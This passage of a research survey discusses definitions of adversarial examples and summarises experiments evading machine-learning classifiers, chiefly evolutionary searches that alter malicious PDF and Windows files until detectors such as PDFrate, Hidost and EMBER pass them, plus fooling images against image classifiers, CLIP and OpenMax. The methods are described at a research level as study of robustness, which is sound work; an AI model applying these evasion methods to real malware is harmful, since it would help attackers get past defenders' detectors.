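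The group kept the norm limit as a standard restriction on the attacker, but their definition no longer depends on it to determine which answers are correct. If we remove the limit in the one-dimensional example, the perfect classifier still has a risk of 0. The classifier that switches at 0.1 has a risk of 0.45, because an attacker can move any correctly labelled positive input into the mislabelled stretch without changing its true label.

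Muthukumar and colleagues leave the norm out of their definition. A change is adversarial if the result is still a valid input and has the same true label as the original, but the classifier labels it wrongly. Their example is a photograph of a rose hip with several alterations that all measure 240/255 in L∞, thirty times the usual limit for small colour images. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave a picture of a rose hip, while another alteration turns it into a picture of something else. Because all the alterations are the same size, no limit on L∞ can separate those that preserve the true label from the one that changes it. The definition of robustness does include a limit when they measure it, but they judge size in a different way.

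Liu's classification helps distinguish these proposals by treating the size of a change (small or unrestricted) as independent of whether it alters the true label. Suggala's group specified which label changes to allow but kept the size limit. The original error-region definition also restricts inputs to a ball around x. Correcting what counts as a mistake therefore doesn't, by itself, make these definitions cover the spammer's picture composed from scratch or the heavily rewritten malicious file.

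### Distance as the oracle measures it

Another option is to keep the requirement of closeness but change who judges it. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, argue that earlier definitions overlooked the oracle. They describe both the classifier and the oracle as extracting features from the input and then making a simple decision based on them. A human oracle reading a handwritten 0, for instance, ignores the background pixels, but a classifier might not.

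Each therefore has its own distance, measured between its own features. Let g be the oracle's feature extraction and d its distance. An altered input x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) ≠ f(x),  d(g(x), g(x′)) < δ,  and c(x′) = c(x).

This definition drops the pixel norm and requires x′ to be close to x only in the respects that matter to the oracle. Wang's group then prove that a classifier whose answers don't change erratically has essentially no adversarial examples of this kind exactly when any two inputs that are close together for the oracle are also close together for the classifier.

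A single unnecessary feature is therefore enough to ruin robustness, however accurate the classifier is. If the classifier uses a feature that the oracle ignores, an attacker can change that feature freely, which may make a large difference to the classifier and none to the oracle. The group also point out that robustness alone is of little use, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust.

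Another consequence, which they summarise as "norm doesn't matter", needs more caution because it is about vanishingly small changes. If classifier and oracle use the same features, the classifier is robust even if the two measure distance with different norms. The proof relies on the fact that a change that shrinks to zero under one norm also shrinks to zero under the other, however large the factor between them. For a ball of fixed size, the choice of norm matters a great deal, because in a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, a change can be 55 times as large in L2 as in L∞.

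How much the closeness condition still excludes depends on the oracle. A person looking at photographs notices many things besides the label, so d can be large even when the label is the same. If the oracle is an isolated machine that records only what a program does, two programs that do the same thing are at distance zero even if they share no lines of code, so the condition excludes nothing the attacker would want to do.

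### Evans's oracle definition

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, started from the case of the isolated machine. His group had built an evolutionary search for malicious files that detectors miss, and the files it found could differ a lot from the files it started from. In a lecture abstract, Evans (2017) concluded that the field needed a better definition because real adversaries "are not limited to small distortions". Announcing a keynote the next year, Evans (2018) wrote that the prevailing definitions were unlikely to be right.

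The keynote itself, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), offers a replacement. Let t be the label the attacker wants and B(x) the behaviour of x that we care about. Then x′ is an adversarial example for a seed x if

f(x′) = t  and  B(x′) = B(x).

For malware, t is "benign" and B is the harm the file does. The definition requires no other connection between x′ and x. Evans's oldest example is the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift but which behaved as an invading army. Of the workshop papers whose definition he could identify, six used distance and three used an oracle.

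If B is the true label, this is Suggala et al.'s definition without the norm limit, except that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. B can also be narrower, so that two malicious files that do different kinds of harm are not adversarial examples for each other. This suits an attacker who has a particular program to deliver. But the definition still requires a seed whose behaviour is preserved, so it doesn't cover a file built from scratch. The error-region condition does cover such a file, because c(x′) depends only on the new file.

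Evans listed three problems with the distance definition, which he named after Biggio. One is that "every model with boundaries has adversarial examples". A classifier that gives at least two different answers must have a boundary where its answer changes, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Even a perfect classifier therefore has adversarial examples under this definition, so their existence doesn't show that a model is defective.

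That objection to the definition is sound, but it is weaker against robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured only within balls around test inputs, so a perfect classifier can score 100% if none of those balls crosses the true boundary. Evans added that the usual drawings, with a few points near a line, are misleading because in thousands of dimensions every sample lies near the boundaries of every class. But he was describing the boundaries of trained networks. If a network puts a boundary close to a clear photograph of a cat, where people see none, the network is at fault and its score should reflect that.

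He also called the distance limit a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength". This is his most serious objection for security, and the search by Gilmer's group for real attackers who need invisible changes supports it. Comparing the classifier's answer with the right label doesn't resolve this objection if x′ still has to stay in the ball.

Evans's remaining complaint was that all adversarial examples count equally under the distance definition. They also count equally under his own definition, since an altered file either meets its two conditions or doesn't. This is true of any yes-or-no definition, and the remedy is to weight the examples afterwards, for instance by the attacker's effort or by the harm the errors do. Evans's figures show how much the effort can vary. In one query-based attack on CIFAR-10 images, the 20 easiest images needed an average of 15,795 queries each, compared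 with 60,378 overall. Both kinds of weighting can be used with the norm ball, so this complaint gives little reason to prefer one definition over the other.

### Labels far from the data

All the definitions that work without a distance limit require someone to supply the true label of x′, or at least to check that it hasn't changed. Liu sets the error-region version aside because the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set. The corrupted-instance risk is much easier to work with because it can't exceed the prediction-change risk plus the ordinary error rate, a bound that *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses. Estimating both terms takes only the classifier and some labelled data, with no labels for altered inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the prediction-change risk is 0.20 and the error rate is 0.05, so the bound is 0.25, and the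 actual corrupted-instance risk is 0.20. The error-region risk has no such bound, as the detector with 40 features shows.

Definitions with a distance limit are convenient partly because they assume that every point in the norm ball has the original input's label. Zhao remarks that many of these points may not be natural data samples, so applying the original's label to them is an extrapolation, though usually a safe one for a small ball around a clear photograph.

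Further from the original input, the data may not determine the correct label. Gourdeau gives a simple case in which two features always agree in the data and the true label depends on one of them, so no amount of training data can reveal which. An attacker who changes one of the two creates an input on which the candidate rules disagree. Whatever the learner chooses, its error-region risk is at least one half for one of the candidates. Gourdeau extends this to a general theorem that, outside a few trivial cases, no method can learn from random labelled examples alone and guarantee low error-region risk for every distribution of data, even if the attacker may change only one bit. Such guarantees exist for the corrupted-instance risk, because the learner can assign each training example's label to the whole ball around that example.

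A learner does better if it can query an oracle about a large enough region around a training input. The oracle Gourdeau considers either confirms that the classifier is correct throughout the region or returns a counterexample. If the region is smaller than the attacker's ball, robust learning for every distribution remains impossible for a wide variety of problems. If the region is as large as the ball, Gourdeau gives methods that work. By the same reasoning, a defender who assumes no distance limit on the attacker needs an oracle that can judge any input.

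Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier can still be useful when such an oracle exists, because in many security applications the classifier is faster. A company may not be able to run every incoming file in an isolated machine before delivering it, but it can run the files that a test attack produces. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person, who may decide that a picture shows nothing on the list. Muthukumar and colleagues exclude such invalid inputs from their definition, so somebody still has to decide which inputs are valid.

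## Evolutionary search experiments on malware classifiers

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) built a program to search for adversarial examples. It imitated an attacker by repeatedly altering a malicious PDF file until a detector classified it as harmless. The program could change the file by any amount as long as the file remained malicious, which they checked by opening each altered version on an isolated machine. Two years later, David Evans proposed defining adversarial examples by behaviour instead of distance.

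The group acknowledged that a more skilful attacker could still evade a detector that withstands such a search. But a detector isn't robust if a fairly simple program can evade it.

### How the search worked

The two targets were research classifiers that had done extremely well in their designers' own tests. Both classify a PDF by its structure, without opening it. PDFrate uses 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the size of the file. Its designers documented 135 of them, and the experiment used a copy built on those 135. The copy consists of many decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. Hidost, which was designed to resist evasion, uses 6,087 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the document has an object at a particular place in its internal structure. Its score is the file's distance from the boundary between the two classes,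 positive on the malicious side.

The imagined attacker can submit any number of files and see their scores, but knows nothing about the classifier except roughly what kind of features it uses. The search starts with randomly altered copies of one seed. The isolated machine runs every candidate and the classifier scores it. Writing s(x) for the classifier's score and t for its threshold, the fitness of a candidate x is

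t − s(x) if x still behaves like the seed, and the lowest possible value if it doesn't.

A positive fitness means the candidate is an evasive variant. The program replaces broken candidates and repeats the usual evolutionary cycle until it succeeds or runs out of generations. The formula compares the candidate with the seed only in behaviour, so it does not reward keeping the file itself close to the seed.

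Each seed, when opened, tried to contact certain internet addresses and download more malware. The oracle only had to check that a variant tried to contact the same addresses, which is easier than recognising malware in general. The check wasn't perfectly reliable. When the group ran each unaltered seed ten times, the most common result appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half of them for the least consistent seeds. Still, a file that contacts those addresses must have run the attacker's code, which is better evidence than the presence of that code in the file.

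The archive held 10,980 malicious PDFs, but only 1,384 were distinct files that the group's software could process and that showed malicious behavior in the isolated machine. PDFrate caught 1,378 of these and Hidost only 502. Hidost therefore missed almost two thirds of the working malware before any attempt at evasion, although the group had first rewritten the files in a standard form, which may have affected the result. The 500 files that both classifiers caught became the seeds. Each exploited one of two known flaws in PDF-reading software, so they are a narrow sample of malware. The group said that most of the exclusions came from the limits of its test machine, which a real attacker wouldn't share.

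### Variants for every seed

The search found evasive variants for all 500 seeds on both classifiers. On one ordinary desktop computer, it produced 16,985 variants for PDFrate in just under six days and 2,859 for Hidost in about two days. It spent most of that time running files in the isolated machine.

The 500 successes aren't independent. When a series of changes worked on one seed, the program tried it on later ones, and it often worked again, so an attacker can often reuse the work done on one file for others. A single change was enough to get 155 of the seeds past PDFrate. The "500 out of 500" result reflects a smaller number of weaknesses, each shared by many seeds.

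*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, the 2013 paper that introduced Hidost, had reported a very different result. Its experiment copied all the features of the file that the classifier considered most clearly benign into 5,000 malicious files. The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. The paper called the attack the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" and admitted to having no rigorous explanation for such robustness. A simpler version of the classifier, with a straight boundary between the classes, detected only about half the malicious files under the same attack.

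That test altered lists of features rather than working files, which made the attack easier because nothing had to keep functioning. But it also assumed that an attacker can only add features, because removing part of a malicious file might break it. Xu and colleagues found that removal often doesn't break the file. Of their 2,859 Hidost variants, 2,077 had both gained and lost features, and 21 had only lost some.

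The assumption doesn't explain the whole difference, because the other 761 variants had only gained features, as the designers' test allowed. The designers made one large change to every file, copying in everything from a benign file, while the search tried many changes on each file and kept the ones that helped. Copying everything worked poorly against this classifier, and a smaller set of well-chosen additions worked better.

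### Four ways to measure one change

Xu and colleagues describe one PDFrate variant in detail. It contained material from a benign document and behaved the same way as the seed.

| | Seed | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 70 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 |
| File size | 36,028 | 503,739 |
| PDFrate score | 0.998 | 0.43 |

In all, 25 of the 135 features changed and the file grew to 14 times its original size, which few people would call a small perturbation.

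The difference between the two files is harder to quantify. With the features in their raw units, the L2 distance between them is about 468,700, nearly all of it from file size. Yet file size had almost no effect on PDFrate. When the group changed only the seed's file size to match the variant's, the score moved by 0.001. When they reset the variant's font count to zero, the score rose by 0.392, back above the threshold of 0.5. Font count was the most influential feature, but it adds almost nothing to the distance. A researcher could rescale the features, but choosing the scales means deciding in advance which features matter.

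L∞ distance can't separate small changes from large ones on Hidost, because its features are all 0 or 1 and any change has a distance of 1, the maximum. Counting the search's alterations doesn't help much either. The longest series of changes used against Hidost had 85 steps and worked on 198 seeds, but only 23 features changed across all of those seeds. Many steps were redundant, and the group noted that 23 would have been enough. Depending on the measure, the distance is 85 steps, at most 23 in L0, at most 4.8 in L2, or 1 in L∞. On PDFrate, the number of steps didn't even indicate how many seeds a series would work on. One series of 189 steps succeeded on only two seeds, while a single change succeeded on 155.

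Twenty-three features out of 6,087 is less than 0.4%, so a defender of the distance definition could reasonably say that these variants were close to their seeds in Hidost's feature space. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't have to stay close to the seed, but not that every successful attack moves far from it.

How far a file has moved also depends on which classifier's features are used to measure the distance. The variants made to evade PDFrate changed its features drastically but left Hidost's largely unchanged, so they evaded Hidost for only two of the 500 seeds. Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 seeds. Changing the structure that Hidost's features are based on also tends to alter PDFrate's counts.

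Hidost's designers had seen an extreme case of this outside the laboratory. In one week of October 2012, a public scanning service received 1,842 malicious PDFs that differed in their bytes but had identical Hidost features. The distance between them in feature space was therefore zero, and Hidost missed them all because they fell just on the benign side of its boundary. They accounted for most of its 37% miss rate that week. Hidost caught a related group of 2,595 files that had 11 additional features. The designers suspected that one source had generated most of these files automatically, but there is no sign that whoever ran it was targeting Hidost.

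### Superficial features

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that both classifiers relied on superficial features, which differ between the malicious and benign files in the training data but have little to do with what makes a file harmful. Fonts are their clearest example. A genuine document almost always contains text and therefore fonts. Most of the malware in the training set had none, because the attack doesn't need them. Missing fonts were therefore a good sign of malware until attackers had a reason to add them.

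An isolated machine that only monitors network requests ignores fonts, pages, titles and most of what a reader would see. Across all the PDFrate variants, the search changed 68 of the classifier's features, about half. This is a practical case of Wang, Gao and Qi's theorem about unnecessary features, and Yanjun Qi worked on both papers.

The evidence for this explanation is strong in the worked example, where restoring one feature was enough to get the file detected again. The group's broader claim, that all the features of both classifiers are probably unreliable in this way, goes beyond what they tested. They also doubted that a larger training set would help, because nobody can collect malware that doesn't exist yet. They recommended features that depend on the meaning of a file's contents and are hard to change without disrupting the attack.

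There is a limit that no amount of training can overcome. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a classifier computes from a file x. If a malicious file x′ and a benign file b have

φ(x′) = φ(b),

then every classifier that uses only φ must give them the same label, and it will be wrong about one of them. The fault in that case lies with the choice of features, and a better boundary wouldn't fix it. How many of the evasive variants come near this limit depends on how close they are to benign files.

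### Distance to the nearest known file

Each variant descended from a seed and included material from a few benign PDFs, which the group chose because the classifiers scored them as especially harmless. A variant can therefore be far from its seed and still be near a benign file. The variant with 70 fonts and 230 objects no longer fits PDFrate's model of typical malware, and its font and object counts resemble those of an ordinary long document.

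Xu and colleagues compared the variants with their seeds but did not report how far any variant was from the nearest file in the training data. The later malware studies that repeated or extended their work measured the number of steps, the bytes added or the growth of the file, none of which is a distance to the nearest known file.

The missing measurement wouldn't be difficult in principle. Each classifier was trained on 10,000 files, so a researcher could compute the distance in feature space from each variant to the nearest training file and compare it with the typical distance between two ordinary files. Scaling PDFrate's features would still be a problem, but for Hidost the researcher could simply count the features that differ.

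If the variants lie among benign files, the features are inadequate and the defender needs better ones. If they lie in regions with almost no training data, the classifier has little basis for its predictions there, and it might do better to flag unfamiliar files for a closer look. Borrowing benign material probably draws variants towards benign files, as the extra term in the attack by Biggio's group did, but nobody can say how strongly without the measurement. The 2016 results are therefore evidence against requiring adversarial examples to be close to a seed, but they don't show whether adversarial examples can be far from all the training data.

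### The same seeds with less information

Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the classifier's scores might make their attack infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested this with the same 500 seeds and the same two classifiers. The attack program received only the classifier's decision to accept or reject each file, and it still found evasive variants for every seed.

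Without scores, they needed another way to tell which candidates were promising, and they found one in a pair of distances. Suppose a program keeps altering a malicious file at random. After m steps the file stops doing harm, and after r steps the detector starts to accept it. If

r < m,

then somewhere along the way there is a file that the detector accepts and that still works. For one seed, m averaged 42 and r averaged 60 against Hidost, so random changes usually broke the file before they disguised it.

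Unlike distance from the seed alone, these distances let us compare the classifier with the oracle. A perfect detector would accept a file as soon as it became harmless, so r and m would always be equal. Among 200 altered copies of that one seed, the correlation between r and m was only 0.34. Hidost's decision was thus only weakly related to whether the file was dangerous, although results from a single seed can't show how typical that is.

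Selecting the better candidates made the search faster but wasn't necessary for it to succeed. Dang and colleagues also ran a program that made random changes and never kept the better results, and it too found evasive variants for all 500 seeds on both classifiers. It took an average of 6.7 hours per seed on Hidost, compared with five minutes for their guided method. Evasive variants of these files must be fairly common if random search can find them.

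The success rate fell when they made the classifiers stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries for each seed. Under the strictest conditions, their method succeeded on 35% of the seeds with PDFrate and 62% with Hidost. Xu and colleagues' search succeeded on 26% and 50% when run without reusing changes from earlier seeds. A stricter threshold may be a practical defence, since PDFrate's designers had reported that moving the threshold within a wide range made little difference on ordinary files. But a search that stops after a fixed number of queries can't show that no evasive variant exists.

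### Windows programs

Research on Windows malware has given distance a different role. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, used a genetic algorithm that looks for the altered program x′ with the lowest value of

f(x′) + λ × (amount of material added).

Here f is the detector's maliciousness score and λ is the penalty for each added byte. In 2013, Biggio's group had represented the attacker's effort with a fixed limit. In this version, the attacker may add a lot of material, up to a generous maximum, but the penalty discourages it. Changing λ shows how much the detector's score rises as the attacker adds less.

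One detector, built from decision trees, normally caught 95% of malware. The results against it with different size penalties were as follows.

| Average amount added | Malware still detected |
|---|---|
| 356 KB | 57% |
| 643 KB | 22% |
| 1,227 KB | 14% |

Larger additions helped the attacker, so a test that allowed only small ones would have made this detector look much safer. The content of the additions also mattered, since random bytes barely reduced detection while material from benign programs reduced it a lot. This fits the explanation that the detector relies on superficial features, because the added material never runs and so doesn't change what the program does.

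Demetrio and colleagues then submitted 200 of the altered programs to an online service that runs 70 commercial antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 46.56 to 34.50. The search had never queried those engines, so some of the research detector's weakness carried over to them, but about three quarters of the detections remained.

They didn't run the altered programs to check that they still worked, relying instead on changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour. That assumption can fail with other methods. For one automatic generator of altered Windows programs, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples against Ensemble Learning-based Windows PE Malware* (2023) reports that every output was a validly formatted file, but 94% would run and only 62% were still malicious. Counting every file that passed the detector as a successful evasion would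 have included many harmless files that the detector had classified correctly. To rule out such failures, researchers have proposed formal guarantees that a change preserves a program's function.

Other evolutionary searches on Windows programs differ in how they treat similarity. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes a genetic programming method called AIMED that scores candidates on similarity, detection and whether they still function. How far its variants are from the original program therefore depends partly on its designers' choices, so AIMED is weaker evidence on whether closeness is necessary than a search that ignores similarity.

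### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Older research classifiers remain easy to evade. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) applied five automatic generators, including the genetic search by Demetrio's group, to two large collections of Windows malware. The main target was EMBER, a widely used open classifier from 2018. For 98.4% of the files EMBER had caught in one collection and 92.2% in the other, at least one modified version evaded it. The genetic search tended to produce the largest files, and in the second collection it increased file size by more than 1,000% on average.

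These figures need some care because EMBER had caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the unaltered malware, and Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked. In the first collection, EMBER also flagged as malicious 3,001 files that it had passed before they were altered. A generator aimed at a different classifier had altered nearly all of them. The evasions developed against EMBER carried over poorly to the ten leading antivirus products in the test, most of which resisted well.

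Commercial products have an advantage over research classifiers because they combine several kinds of detection. Their makers keep the details secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built their own layered detector in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first layer looks for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. The second is a classifier that examines the file without running it, and the third evaluates the program's behavior in a simulated computer. They used genetic algorithms to produce variants of 700 malicious programs and attacked the detector with them.

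In the most robust version of the system, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks. When the attackers knew the signatures and avoided triggering them, that share fell to about 25%. Whether a signature catches a file depends on whether the pattern is still there, not on how much the file has been altered.

The third layer helped less than you would expect from the argument about superficial features. It classifies files by their behaviour, which these attacks left unchanged, yet it rarely stopped a file that had got past the second layer. Ponte and colleagues point out that behavioural classifiers are less accurate than the others even on ordinary files, so the malware this layer missed would probably have got past it unmodified too. Features closer to the harm are harder for an attacker to manipulate, but a classifier still has to learn to use them well.

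The attacks in that study evolved variants against the early layers, then tested them on the complete detector. None searched against the whole system, because running each candidate in the simulated computer would have taken too long. Ponte and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on the detector's robustness.

PDF detection has moved towards deeper features as well. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the features of PDFrate and Hidost as surface-level. Its own classifier uses a language model to represent the contents of each object in a document and a graph to represent how the objects refer to one another. Under a genetic attack, this classifier kept an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 for two older classifiers hardened against evasion. The attack changed the classifiers' features directly without producing a working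 file, and it had to take a different form for the new classifier's different kind of features. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't repeat the 2016 experiment.

The same group ran a more realistic test by inserting malicious content into a benign document. The resulting files were close to a known harmless file, and the researchers confirmed in an isolated machine that the attack still worked. The best version of their classifier caught all of these files. Other versions of the same design, with different language models or less training material, caught fewer than half. Deeper features evidently don't guarantee robustness, and small differences in how a classifier learns them can determine whether it detects the attack.

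Evolutionary search is no longer clearly the strongest method of attack. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to train a program to evade Android malware detectors. The program saw only the detectors' final labels, yet it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors. That rate was at least a fifth higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier methods.

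Malware that was not evolved in a laboratory provides similar evidence. *EMBER2024* (2025), the successor to the 2018 dataset, includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on a public scanning service missed at first. Its standard classifier ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one 99.69% of the time in the ordinary test, but 95.42% of the time when the malicious file comes from this group. This makes the chance of a wrong ranking about 15 times as high. Another measure, which also reflects how many flagged files are malicious, drops from 0.9971 to 0.5722. This drop is larger partly because malicious files were much scarcer in the harder test.

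The dataset also contains 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. On these, the second measure was 0.8992, although malicious files were scarcer still. The classifier therefore had less trouble with unknown families than with the files that had evaded antivirus products. This suggests that unfamiliar malware isn't necessarily the hardest to detect, but it doesn't directly test distance, because a new family may be close to the old ones in feature space.

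## Image experiments that start from noise or a generative model

The malware searches all began with a working malicious file, and running each variant in an isolated machine could show whether it was still harmful. Some image searches begin without such an example, and an image can't be run to check what it shows. In the best-known case, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. They instead evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns but that image classifiers labelled with near certainty, which they called fooling images.

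### Evolving images from nothing

The search scored each image by the classifier's confidence, the probability it gave to a class, and kept the best image found so far for every class. At each step, it picked one of these images at random, altered it and scored the result for every class. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image. The score did not depend on any distance between images or on human judgment.

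Nguyen's group made images in two ways. One method started from random pixels and altered their values independently. The other evolved small networks that calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such networks to evolve recognisable pictures by choosing the images they liked, so the second method could produce recognisable images.

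The digit classifier mislabelled fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits, yet with either method its median confidence in the fooling images reached 99.99% by 200 generations. To test whether a larger training set would help, the group also attacked AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. With random pixels, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With pattern networks, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly.

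Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. When the group removed some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network had learned parts and textures better than the overall structure of objects. PDFrate had a similar weakness in its reliance on fonts.

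Classifiers can also make confident errors on plain random noise, without an evolutionary search for images that fool them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier. It gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. They attributed this to the almost linear behaviour of these networks, which makes their scores grow more extreme as an input moves away from the training data. A different kind of network, which responds only near points it has learned, made no such errors, but it generalises poorly.

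However, random noise doesn't let an attacker choose the label. A CIFAR-10 network classified about half of its confidently mislabelled noise samples as frogs and none as aeroplanes. Nguyen's group had tried the harder task of finding an image for every class.

### Other networks and retraining

Some fooling images also work on networks that the search never queried. Nguyen's group trained two networks of the same design from different random starting values. On average, 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns evolved on one network got the same label from the other, as did 46.0% of the digit patterns. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about a fifth of the patterns got the same label. A search against the averaged outputs of three networks still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

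The group then tried to make the networks harder to fool by adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class. They trained a new network on this data and ran the search again. For digits, they repeated this until they had 15 networks. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. For ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

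The group suspected that the two cases differed because computed patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. They gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had evidently learned to detect the style of images made by pattern networks, which is less useful than learning whether a picture shows the object.

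A decade later, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches. They first used the original number of queries to the classifier, then raised it to 50,000 per class. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Random pixels, original search | Random pixels, longer search | Patterns, original search | Patterns, longer search |
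|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

The main finding of 2015 still holds for these networks, and the transformer was especially easy to fool with random pixels. But the low result for random pixels on AlexNet came from stopping early, since the median rose to nearly 100% with about six times as many queries. Gupta and colleagues' own search method, which starts from a black image, reached medians of 97% to 99.6% after changing less than 4% of the pixels.

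Retraining helped much less than it had in 2015. After Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class, the pattern search lost only a few points on AlexNet and the transformer and gained some on ResNet-50. Random pixels no longer fooled ResNet-50, where the median fell to 2.6%, but the median still exceeded 99% on the other two networks. The two results are hard to compare directly because Gupta and colleagues retrained only each network's final layer, while Nguyen's group retrained the whole network.

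### Is a confident label for static a mistake?

A classifier that must choose from 1,000 classes has no correct answer for an image of static. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an older term, "rubbish class", for inputs that belong to none of the categories, and treated them as related to adversarial examples but distinct. They wanted a classifier to assign nearly equal probability to every class when given such an input. By that standard, the error in labeling static "lion" with 99% confidence is the high confidence rather than the choice of label.

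Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, excluded such images explicitly. Their oracle o gives labels only for a set O of images that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any image x for which

x is in O  and  f(x) ≠ o(x).

This definition mentions neither a seed nor a distance, but it excludes static, which lies outside O, whatever the classifier does with it. To use the definition, someone must decide which images are realistic enough. Nguyen's group judged for themselves that their images were unrecognisable, and later studies tested whether people can guess the labels.

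Some tasks, such as face unlock on a phone and image search, have a correct answer even when the image is only noise. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They looked for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An unrecognisable image found by evolution scored between 0.32 and 0.38 with all ten titles, and one found by following gradients scored about 0.54. A search for the *Mona Lisa* should return the painting first, so ranking either image above it is an error even without a "none of these" label.

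Freiberger and colleagues also tried starting from an ordinary picture and limiting how far each pixel could change, but this worked only when the limit was larger than is usual for such attacks. Testing only within a small norm ball would have missed this weakness.

None of this work shows exactly how far fooling images are from known photographs. Nguyen's group drew them far from the training data in a diagram but reported no distances, and the results of the PDF experiments also lack distances.

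### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

One reply is that a classifier should decline to label anything unlike its training data. The correct output for static would then be "unknown", and any other label would be an error. Declining can therefore work as a defence, but it gives no reason to exclude distant inputs from the definition of adversarial examples.

A simple version rejects images on which the classifier has low confidence. Fooling images defeat it because their confidence is high. The usual final step of a network explains how that can happen with little evidence. It turns a score vⱼ for each class into a probability:

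P(class j) = e^(vⱼ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ)).

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With three classes, scores of 12, 5 and 5 give the first class a probability of 99.8%, and so do scores of 2, −5 and −5. A class can therefore have a probability near 100% for an image even if its score is low, as long as the other scores are much lower.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaced this step with OpenMax, which uses the whole list of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, while a fooling image may raise only the hammerhead score. For each class, OpenMax stores the average list of scores from correctly classified training images. The farther a new image's list is from that average, the more of the class's score OpenMax moves to an extra "unknown" class. This is a distance test,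 but it measures distance from a typical member of the class, using the network's own features.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from categories the network was not trained on, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen's group. OpenMax was right on 3,450 more images than a confidence threshold and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. Stricter settings rejected more fooling images but also more ordinary photographs. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image that passed the whole check would also look right to a person.

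That hope failed two years later, when Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested OpenMax in *Adversarial Robustness*. They first confirmed that it rejected two of the 2015 patterns and two images of random noise, none of which had been designed to get past it. They then altered each image so that its scores resembled the stored average for a chosen class. OpenMax accepted the altered images as that class in about 95% to 98% of attempts, although they were still unrecognisable. The same attack on eight ordinary photographs succeeded at least 97% of the time with barely visible changes.

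Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found the same pattern with newer detectors. Borji reversed the usual distance condition, requiring each altered image to be at least a set distance from the original while the network's label stayed the same. At an L2 distance of about 16, roughly as far as random noise would be, a CIFAR-10 network still gave every image its original label with almost complete confidence. In 12 judgements at that distance, five people named the right class 8% of the time and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The sample was tiny, but the images had largely become coloured noise. If "none of these" is a permitted answer, these images are invariance-based adversarial examples, because the true label has changed and the prediction has not.

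Detectors based on confidence caught none of Borji's images. A detector based on distance from familiar images in the network's feature space caught all of them, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. Borji then made the attack reduce that feature distance as well. The detector caught none of the new images, although they were as far from their originals in pixels as before, and the attack still worked at least 99% of the time.

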